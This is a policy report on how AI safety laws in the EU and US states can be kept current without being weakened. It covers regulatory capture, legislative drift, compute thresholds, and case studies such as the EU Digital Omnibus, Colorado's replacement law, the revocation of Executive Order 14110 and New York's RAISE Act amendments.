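# Keeping AI safety rules up to date while protecting them from being weakened

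## Why AI safety rules must change, and why change exposes them to pressure

An AI safety rule is a legal duty on companies that build or supply AI systems to look for serious harm those systems could cause, and to report or reduce it. Legislators in the European Union and several American states have written such rules, but the technology still changes markedly from year to year, so parts of any rule are likely to go out of date soon after it takes effect. Each rule therefore needs a procedure for changing it. Companies, officials and later legislative majorities can use that same procedure to seek less protection for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. Here, an *update* means a change that new evidence supports, whether it makes a rule stricter or looser. A *weakening* means a change that lowers protection without evidence that the protection is unneeded or ineffective.

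### Five laws and their layers

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of the existing laws. It applies across all sectors and has its own provisions for general-purpose models, the broad systems behind chatbots. The American laws are narrower and concentrate on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025. It mainly requires large developers to write and follow protocols for catastrophic risk and to publish reports on their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. The state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further by requiring large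 developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is still a bill. It would put similar duties into federal law and, as introduced, stop states from imposing their own.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (as worded before enactment) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) share most of their vocabulary. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a cut-off known as a *compute threshold*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death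 or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it assesses and manages those risks.

What a company actually has to do depends on several texts stacked on one another, with different people in charge of each.

| Layer | Who can change it | Instance |
|---|---|---|
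| Statute | The legislature, by passing another statute | The 10^26 threshold in New York and Illinois |
| Agency regulation | An agency, within the power that the statute gives it | Minimum contents of company frameworks, under the FRONTIER Act |
| Guidance | The agency, usually with less procedure | The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency |
| Technical standard | A standards body, where companies often sit at the table | The outside standards that fill in detail under the EU AI Act |
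| Company document | The company | A developer's frontier AI framework |

Statutes and regulations are hard to change. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) expect the EU AI Act itself to be difficult to amend, but they list several easier routes within it, including European Commission acts that alter certain key provisions and a code of practice for general-purpose models. To change a regulation, a US agency normally has to publish a draft, take written public comments and respond to the important ones, a procedure called notice and comment. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) follows the administrative-law scholar Thomas McGarity in arguing that when this procedure becomes too burdensome, agencies avoid it and make policy through guidance and informal enforcement, which the public has less chance to see or contest.

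Executive orders, which fall outside this stack, are the easiest to undo. President Biden signed one on AI safety in October 2023 that included binding reporting requirements, and President Trump revoked it fifteen months later.

The lowest level of rules is the framework a company writes for itself and must follow. If a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But the developer may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within thirty days.

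### Frozen rules and eroded rules

A safety rule can fail because the technology changes and the rule does not. According to Kolt and colleagues, training compute grew by an average of four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. The EU took almost three years, from April 2021 to March 2024, to move the AI Act from proposal to approval, and at that rate training compute would grow roughly 60 to 110 times in the same period. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, recount that the original proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Foundation models have no single use and fitted none of its tiers, so negotiators had to add provisions for them midway. Reuel and Undheim think that if these models had become widespread after enactment, the Act might have been largely ineffective for them.

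Compute grows fairly steadily, but particular abilities are harder to foresee. Kolt and colleagues note that a model's average training error falls predictably as developers add compute and data, while the skill to do a specific task can seem to appear all at once. A fixed compute threshold can therefore go wrong in either direction. If training methods become more efficient, dangerous models can fall below it. If ordinary models exceed it and turn out to be harmless, the rule burdens companies needlessly, and they can fairly complain. The California Legislature anticipated the first problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

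The other failure is erosion, in which protection shrinks while the danger remains. It can be hard to distinguish from a repair at the time. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that, after pressure from the technology industry, the RAISE Act as signed required less of developers than the version the legislature had passed. Governor Kathy Hochul gave a different reason, objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both accounts can be true, and neither settles whether the change was an update or a weakening.

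The same argument arose in Europe when the Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act before all of it applied. Commentators attributed the decision to pressure from the Trump administration, and civil society groups feared losing protections they had worked hard to get. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, were uneasy with the certainty on both sides. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour but neglected the boilers, which exploded. In their view, AI regulators may also have picked the wrong danger, and revising rules as they learn is a normal part of the job.

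Reviews that let regulators learn also give people a chance to lobby for weaker rules. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official review the rules for company frameworks at least once a year and the coverage thresholds at least once every two years, which adds up to at least fifteen reviews over a decade. Reuel and Undheim, who favour fast and flexible regulation, list regulatory capture among its risks, meaning that a regulator or legislature comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the rule's public purpose.

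### Why a few companies out-organise the public

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard explanation of why a few companies can out-lobby a much larger public. As an invented example, suppose that dropping one safety duty would save five companies $20 million a year each and cost 300 million people an average of $1 a year each in added risk. The public would lose $300 million a year and the companies would gain $100 million, so the duty is worth keeping. Yet each company has reason to spend millions lobbying against it, while hardly any citizen has reason to spend an afternoon defending it. Citizens also get the protection whether or not they help defend it, so they have reason to leave the work to others. And five companies can agree to split a lobbying bill much more easily than 300 million people can.

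George Stigler applied this idea to regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), concluding that industries generally obtain their own regulation and shape it to their benefit. This cannot be true of every rule, since industries have fought some rules and lost. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson accounted for such rules by separating the question of whom a rule burdens from that of whom it benefits. A rule that burdens a few and benefits many passes only if a politician or campaigner rouses the public, often after a disaster or scandal. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics. When a rule benefits a few and burdens many, the result is what he called client politics, which goes on quietly and usually favours the few.

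An AI safety rule probably passes from Wilson's first situation to his second over time. Enacting the rule imposes a cost on a handful of developers for everyone's benefit, and it happens when the campaign for the rule is at its height. By the fourth annual review, the question is whether to relieve those developers of some technical requirement, and their compliance staff are still working on the rule after the campaigners have turned to other issues.

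Unequal expertise adds to the imbalance. Reuel and Undheim observe that companies hold most of the knowledge a regulator needs, because few outsiders can afford the computing power to study the largest models, and that outside experts' knowledge can become outdated within months. A regulator may therefore depend on the industry even if no one acts in bad faith.

Organised interests do not always win, though. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll combined AI with data centres, which have local opponents of their own, so it only roughly measures how much voters care about catastrophic risk. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a diffuse public never acts. But Olson's argument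 does give drafters a reason not to count on that attention lasting.

### Two kinds of drift

Concentrated interests can influence a rule through the agency that administers it or through the legislature that can amend it. Political scientists study these routes as two kinds of drift. In two papers from 1987 and 1989, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast studied the first, *bureaucratic drift*, in which an agency departs from what the enacting legislature wanted. Legislators often cannot correct this afterwards. In the United States, a correcting statute needs the approval of both chambers and normally the president, and any one of them that prefers the agency's new position can block it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that legislators therefore try to steer an agency in advance by writing procedures into the law that set whom the agency must hear, what it must prove and how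 long it must wait.

In a comment published in 1992, Kenneth Shepsle added a second problem, *coalitional drift*, in which the agency may be faithful but the legislature changes hands and the new majority has other aims. He argued that preventing one problem worsens the other, because close legislative control stops an agency from straying from the legislature's aims but also lets whoever wins the next election redirect it.

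Suppose a statute covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations and lets an agency change that threshold. The legislators who write it fear that companies will persuade the agency to raise the threshold, so they require the legislature to approve any change. Four years later, better training methods have produced models with the same dangerous abilities at a third of the threshold, and the agency proposes to lower it. By then a majority friendlier to the industry is in office, and it never schedules the vote. If the statute had instead given the decision to a board whose members serve ten-year terms and need nobody's approval, the new majority would have had to pass a statute to stop the lower threshold. But if the board had come to rely on company staff for its information and had raised the threshold, legislators loyal to the original aim would also have had to pass a statute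 to stop it.

The state laws tend to leave their basic definitions to the legislature. The New York office must report each year from 2028 on any updates to the law it recommends, and the Illinois agency must do the same from 2029. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 describes similar advice on the bill's scope from the state's Department of Technology, beginning in 2027. The legislatures decide whether to act on this advice. This prevents an agency from quietly changing a law's scope, but it also means the scope can stay wrong for years if the legislature is inactive or opposed to the law.

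### The case against the rules

Opposition comes from much of the technology industry, the Trump administration, and lawyers and economists who distrust early regulation in general. These groups are not uniformly opposed, however. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, as saying that both large AI developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party auditing.

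The simplest objection is cost. New York's law requires a framework, reports on new models, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours. It also charges large developers for the expenses of the office that supervises them. Most of these duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford them. Hochul's complaint about vagueness is a stronger objection than the expense, because a company cannot budget for a duty without knowing how much it requires.

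Companies and federal legislators also object to each state writing its own AI law. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want national standards partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The evidence so far that state frontier safety laws diverge is mixed. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, and New York rewrote its law to follow California's. But Illinois has an audit requirement that California and New York lack, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A fourth or fifth state could also add a requirement that conflicts with existing laws.

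Another argument against American rules is that if they slow American developers while Chinese developers face nothing similar, the most powerful systems will come from a rival state and the world will be no safer. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Publishing a document takes a developer little time, but having to wait for a licence could cause a long delay. China has imposed binding obligations on providers of generative AI services since August 2023, but this does not show that its developers face comparable duties on catastrophic risk.

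Dickinson makes the broadest case against AI-specific rules. He argues that legislators cannot know enough about a young technology to write good specific rules for it, and that the rules they do write tend to favour established firms, lock in early designs and become too cumbersome to revise. He would leave most of the work to general law on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which courts adapt case by case. He also sees regulatory capture as a reason against new rules, because if large technology companies shape the rules meant for them, those rules may mainly keep out competitors. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reply that waiting is itself a decision, like letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. Kolt and colleagues add that in a fast-spreading crisis, acting early on poor information can do more good than acting late on good information, as with border closures in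 a pandemic. The disagreement depends largely on whether courts can remedy the harm afterwards. They often can when a chatbot defames someone, but when an incident kills thousands, compensation comes too late for the victims and may exceed what the company owns. Dickinson's warning about rules that nobody manages to revise applies in both cases, and is a reason to build in a way to revise them from the start.

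People who want less regulation can also use *entrenchment*, meaning any legal device that makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary rule of its kind. Federal law can displace state law (*preemption*), so if it set a ceiling on state rules, advocates of stricter ones could turn only to Congress. The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains such a ceiling for frontier safety, though Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that its Democratic co-author was reworking the bill after the November elections to displace only weaker state laws. A less conspicuous clause of the July text concerns the compute, revenue and spending thresholds that determine whom the law covers. It requires the Commerce Department to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which could well justify a lower compute threshold, but allows the department only to raise the thresholds. The department could therefore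 release developers from the law by regulation, but Congress would have to pass another statute to cover a dangerous model just below the line.

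## Telling a correction from a weakening

The FRONTIER Act's threshold clause is easy to classify because it lets the Commerce Department raise thresholds but never lower them. Most changes to a safety rule are harder to classify because they come in packages that loosen some provisions and tighten others. Sponsors tend to call the whole package a simplification, while opponents call it a rollback. A reader who trusts neither side can still compare the old text with the new one and examine the basis for the change.

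### Four checks

Four checks help to establish whether a loosening rests on evidence or is a weakening:

- What does the change do to the rule's coverage, duties, enforcement and dates?
- What evidence do its supporters offer, and who produced it?
- Could legislators have solved the stated problem without lowering protection?
- Can a later legislature or official reverse the change, and what would stay lost if they did?

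Coverage, duties, enforcement and dates need separate attention because a legislature can make a rule ineffective by changing only one of them. If a testing duty costs a developer $5 million a year and the legislature cuts the maximum annual fine from $10 million to $1 million, a developer that cares only about money now does better to ignore the duty, even though its wording has not changed. It also helps to judge each provision of a package separately, because a new ban in one article does not make up for a lost duty in another if the two protect different people.

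People often use evidence about a rule's cost in place of evidence about how well it protects. A survey may show that companies spend more than expected on compliance, but that doesn't show whether the rule prevents harm. A legislature may still decide, perhaps rightly, that the protection is not worth the cost. That would be a weakening as this report uses the term, but not necessarily a mistake. Those who supply the evidence may also be biased. Companies know their own costs best but have the most reason to overstate them. An agency that missed its deadlines has some reason to blame the rule, and campaign groups have reason to describe every change as a surrender. Lobbying alone doesn't show whether a change is a correction or a weakening, because a company's complaint can be accurate no matter who paid to deliver it.

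Suppose a law requires accredited laboratories to test AI models from January, but no laboratory has been accredited yet. Legislators could repeal the requirement, postpone it for two years, postpone it until laboratories are accredited, or accept developers' own tests in the meantime. Each option deals with the shortage, so the shortage does not explain why legislators would choose repeal over the other options.

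Weaker evidence may be enough to justify loosening a rule as a trial if officials can easily undo the change. But having the legal power to undo it does not always make that easy. Restoring a duty means winning the original political fight again, usually with less public attention, and products that reached the market in the meantime may remain exempt.

These checks put the burden of proof on whoever wants less protection. An opponent of regulation could fairly object that the original drafters never faced the same burden. That objection is especially fair when a rule has not yet taken effect, as with most of the duties at stake in the European Union, Colorado and New York, because nobody can know how well it works. Even then, the checks can show which cuts match the problem their supporters described.

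### The European Union postpones its high-risk rules

The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk: those with sensitive uses, such as hiring and biometric identification, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. In November 2025, before any of these requirements had started, the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

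The legislators reversed some of the cuts in the Commission's draft and added changes of their own.

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Amendment as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for sensitive uses | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other aids exist, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
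| AI in machinery | Directly under the Act | No change | Moves to the EU's machinery regulation |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Registering systems that a provider considers not high-risk | Required | Dropped | Required, with fewer details |
| Marking AI-generated content, for generators already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | Six months later | Four months later |
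| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The delay had a real cause. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes it to late technical standards and to governments' slowness in setting up national authorities. A standard turns a general duty, such as adequate robustness, into tests and documents that engineers can use, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Without one, a company has to guess what the authorities will accept. Support for tying the duties to standards went beyond the large technology companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, records that the small-business association SME United and the EU's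 Economic and Social Committee also backed it.

Late standards show that compliance would have been costlier and less certain for a while, but not that faulty hiring software does less harm than legislators believed in 2024. The Commission offered little evidence about that harm. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports three consultations in spring 2025 with 718 responses in total, a later call for evidence with 513, and a panel in which 106 small and medium-sized companies answered. Otherwise, the Commission relied mainly on its own internal analysis. It estimated companies' savings but not the harm that might occur during the delay. It made no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no alternatives worth comparing.

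Legislators had alternatives. Niestadt reports that smaller companies mostly asked for guidance and support tools instead of legal changes. The Commission wanted start dates that depended on the standards, while CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, proposed the fixed dates that are in the final law, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Fixed dates make planning easier, but under the Commission's plan the duties would have started on those dates at the latest, and earlier if the standards were ready. Legislators could also have let simpler duties, such as record-keeping, begin on time. In the amendment's preamble, legislators tell the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but if those measures are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

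The postponement will also affect which systems the rules cover after it ends. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and according to the European Union's amendment, one unit sold in time exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules as long as its design does not change significantly. Under the 2024 timetable, it would have had to comply from its first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Nobody can yet say how much protection will be lost, because that depends on how often providers redesign their products and what regulators treat as a significant change. Some postponement looks like a correction because the standards are late, but their lateness is not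 a reason to keep products launched during the postponement exempt afterwards.

It is not yet clear whether the change for machinery is a correction or a weakening. After manufacturers complained of overlapping rules, the amendment moved AI in machines to the machinery regulation. The Commission must now write requirements under that regulation that give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. If it does so on time, little will change except which law contains the duties. If it is late, or if the Parliament or the member states object to its text, the machinery regulation will lack the corresponding duties. The Commission had expected its proposal to leave the Act's effect on fundamental rights unchanged, because the proposal altered neither which systems the Act covers nor what requirements they must meet. That assessment does not cover the machinery change, which the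 legislators added later.

The change to staff training is easier to judge. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that its whole proposal could save up to €429.5 million a year, including €222.75 million from dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI. That duty had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on the missing standards. The stated reasons for dropping it were its cost and its poor fit for companies of different kinds. The change was a weakening, though a mild one after legislators restored a softer duty.

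The amendment barely changes the rules for general-purpose models, which are the EU rules closest to the American frontier laws. It leaves Articles 51 to 55 as they were, including the stricter duties for models that pose systemic risks. The Commission will now assess the code of practice that helps providers comply and publish the result, but it can no longer approve the code by a formal legal act. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, becomes the sole supervisor of most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties. The duties in Articles 51 to 55 were probably kept partly because they already applied and already had a code, so the argument about missing standards was not relevant to them.

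The European Commission argued in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the deal would make the AI Act easier for businesses to follow while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, a lead negotiator for the Parliament, called the ban on apps that undress people in photographs a key part of the Parliament's mandate. The ban, which followed a scandal over the chatbot Grok, is an update because it tightened the Act in response to a new harm.

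Critics said the package favoured large companies. Eva Simon, writing for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, argued that the proposal would delay essential safeguards and give big technology companies what they had lobbied for. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. The two campaign groups compared the Commission's drafts with industry papers and found close matches. In a companion proposal on data protection, for example, the narrower definition of personal data resembles wording that the trade association DigitalEurope had requested. Such matches suggest influence but cannot prove it, because the Commission and the industry may have reached the same view separately. The outcome on AI was also mixed. CCIA Europe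 got the fixed dates it wanted, but only four of the twelve months' grace it had requested for marking AI-generated content. Consumer and civil liberties groups succeeded in keeping the registration duty.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

The history of Colorado's AI Act of 2024 shows how a legislature can give up a rule in stages. The act dealt with algorithmic discrimination, in which automated decisions about jobs, loans or housing unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or age, and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Governor Jared Polis expressed concerns about the law in 2024 and asked for revisions before it took effect (National Law Review). The legislature first moved the start from February to 30 June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department then challenged the law in federal court. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed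 a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 act will never apply (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Enforcement had stopped before the repeal. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed after the lawsuit that he would not enforce the original law that summer. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary order on 27 April blocking enforcement. Both accounts may be accurate, and either Weiser's decision or the court order would have prevented enforcement on the law's start date.

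The replacement removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* explains that it also drops the requirements to run a risk management programme and assess a system's impact every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the remaining duties, which cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. Holland & Knight (2026) add that the new law makes special allowances for insurers, creditors and health providers. But it also voids contract terms that would make another company cover a business's liability for its own discrimination, which could make it harder for the business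 to shift the consequences.

This shift from prevention to disclosure matters because discrimination is often visible only in a pattern of decisions. If a hiring tool rejects 60 percent of older applicants and 30 percent of equally qualified younger ones, a rejected older applicant who receives a notice learns about one decision, which may look reasonable. An employer required to test the tool every year would see both rates. General laws against discrimination still apply in Colorado, but somebody has to find the pattern before using them.

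Supporters can point out that Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both the 2024 act and its replacement, so the change did not come from a hostile new majority. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes the new bill as having broad support from both parties after years of work. Supporters can also argue that a narrower law is more likely to survive in court, and that a law that survives protects people better than one a judge blocks. The pending xAI case makes this argument plausible but not certain, since Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the case could delay the replacement too.

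But nobody had evidence that annual assessments fail to reduce discrimination, because no company had ever had to make one under the law. The debate was based on cost forecasts and legal risk. The legislature could have addressed the cost to small businesses by keeping the assessments only for large employers and lenders, or by requiring them less often. Removing the duty to prevent discrimination is therefore a weakening. Consumer rights may prevent some of the same discrimination, but Colorado cannot begin to find out before 2027. A future legislature could restore the old duties, but it would have no record of how they performed to support its case.

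### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, contained dozens of instructions for federal agencies and a few for companies. Its strongest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, protections against model theft, and safety test results to the government. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make these reports quarterly, but never finalised it.

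President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of other presidential actions. The revocation contained one general justification for the whole list and no findings about AI. In a second order three days later, Trump described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. He directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

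Supporters of the revocation had argued since the 2024 campaign that Biden's order held back innovation. Some critics of the order also thought it stretched the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote for military supply and industrial emergencies, well beyond its purpose. That is a serious legal objection, but the obvious remedy was to ask Congress for a clearer power. Opponents of the revocation replied that the government had lost its only binding way to learn about the most powerful models before their release, and that the duty had required developers to do little more than write a report.

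Of the four changes, this is the clearest weakening. The reporting duty ended completely and at once, and the administration offered no evidence that it was useless. No public evaluation showed the reports to be useful either. With the burden of proof on whoever lowers protection, that lack of evidence counts against the revocation, but someone who thinks new regulation should always have to be justified would count it against the reporting duty.

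The change is also the easiest to reverse legally, because a later president could sign a similar order in a day, but the missing years of reports are harder to recover. Some other work done under Biden outlasted his order. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute in its standards agency to test advanced models. The institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and tested models by voluntary agreement with developers.

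### New York's bargain over the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it in 2026. New York governors often bargain like this because they can otherwise only sign or veto most bills as written.

The amendments changed all four aspects of the law. The June text barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban and relies mainly on published frameworks, reports and disclosure, as California's does. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine fell from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent. The June text defined a large developer by more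 than $100 million in spending on computing. The final law uses revenue instead, so a heavily funded start-up with few sales can now avoid most of the duties. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, rather than 90 days after signing.

Other amendments strengthened the law. They created the office that supervises developers and kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days. They also lowered the casualty threshold for the worst harms from at least 100 people to more than 50.

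Hochul's complaint about vagueness has some merit for the deployment ban, since developers and regulators disagree about how to measure the risk of a rare catastrophe and when that risk becomes unreasonable. A shared standard with California also saves companies from writing two sets of documents. But critics saw the ban as the most important provision. Without it, a developer may honestly disclose a grave danger and still release the model if its own framework allows it.

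It is unclear whether dropping the ban was a correction or a weakening. Nobody had tried to apply it, so there was no evidence that it would have failed, but a duty too vague to enforce might have protected very little. The legislature could have addressed the vagueness more directly by keeping the ban and letting the new office define "unreasonable risk" by regulation. The cut in fines was a weakening, because vague wording might justify a lower fine for breaking a vague duty, but not for failing to report an incident within 72 hours.

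Whether the signed law counts as a weakening also depends on what it is compared with. It protects less than the June text in several respects, but more in every respect than a veto, which was the governor's alternative if talks had failed. Supporters of a rule will often have to choose between a weaker text and no rule at all. Accepting the weaker text can be sensible, as long as they do not then describe the lost provisions as errors.

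### How adopted rules lose force

Legislators often cut provisions from a bill before passing it, as California's did with the audit requirement in SB 53, and federal law can override a state rule. The routes below are open to the government that adopted the rule, and they differ in how much public attention they attract. Repeal requires a recorded vote, but a government can cut an enforcement office's staff through one line in a budget.

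| Route | What happens | Who can do it | Instance | What it takes to restore protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The text stays but its duties start later | The legislature | The EU's high-risk duties; Colorado's move from February to June 2026 | Keeping to the new date, though products sold meanwhile may stay exempt |
| Narrowing | The rule covers fewer companies or asks less of them | The legislature, or an agency with power over definitions | The loss of the RAISE Act's deployment ban | A new statute or regulation |
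| Repeal and replacement | Another statute takes the rule's place | The legislature | Colorado's SB 26-189 | A new statute |
| Revocation | The executive withdraws its own order | A president or governor alone | Executive Order 14110 | A new order |
| Non-enforcement | The rule stays on the books but officials do not apply it | A prosecutor or agency | The Colorado attorney general's decision in 2026 | A change of policy or of officeholder |
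| Loss of funds | The rule stays but its supervisors cannot do their work | Whoever sets the budget | Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body, in 1995 without repealing the law behind it | New money, and time to rebuild the staff |

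## Deciding which parts may change without a new statute, and who may change them

If a legislature lets an agency change a rule's definitions, the rule becomes easier to correct but also easier to narrow. The drafter therefore has to decide, for each provision, whether only another statute may change it.

The usual approach is to put purposes and core duties in the statute and leave numbers and technical definitions to regulations, though some numbers go out of date faster than others. California's SB 53 requires large developers to plan for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. That figure is a judgement about what the public should have to tolerate, so new measurements won't make it obsolete. The law's threshold of 10^26 training operations is an estimate of which models could cause such an incident, and better training methods can make it wrong within a year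 or two.

In practice the division is less clear, because whether the duties apply to anyone can depend on a number. If an official raised the threshold to 10^30, every duty would remain in the statute, but no developer would be subject to it. So a statute that lets an official change a number must also state the number's purpose and how far the official may move it.

### How a fixed compute threshold ages

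Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train, which is the legal threshold, an equally capable model will take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The developer of that last model uses a ninth of the threshold and has no duties under the law, although the model can do everything the first one could.

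*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models built between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, a range wide enough to make a large difference to someone drafting a rule.

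| Halving time | Fall per year | Compute that matches a 10^26 model after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 |

Even this range may be too narrow. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether a model can help someone build a weapon. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that much of the past gain depended on the size of the training run, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, dangerous abilities may take longer to reach small models. But developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let the small model work longer on each answer, and neither adds much to its training compute.

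Meanwhile, training runs are growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Kolt and colleagues. At that rate, a developer whose largest run today is a tenth of the threshold will cross it in 17 to 20 months. Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a forecast of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, but the top of the second range is more than three times the bottom, so the number of models the law will cover in two years is uncertain.

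Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold, while growth in training runs is a reason to raise it. If the law is meant to reach every model as capable as a 10^26 model was at the outset, the threshold should fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If it is meant to reach only models near the frontier, the threshold should rise with the largest runs, to 2.5 × 10^27 at fivefold annual growth. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 225, and better measurements will not close that gap, because it comes from a disagreement about what the law is for. The statute should state the law's purpose, because otherwise an agency with the power to update the number will end up choosing the purpose itself.

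One way to avoid constant updating is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. But the law would stop covering a dangerous type of model once the frontier had moved far enough ahead, even if no one had found a defence against it. Developers would also have trouble knowing in advance whether their models would be covered, since that would depend on what their rivals were training.

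### Compute, revenue or capability

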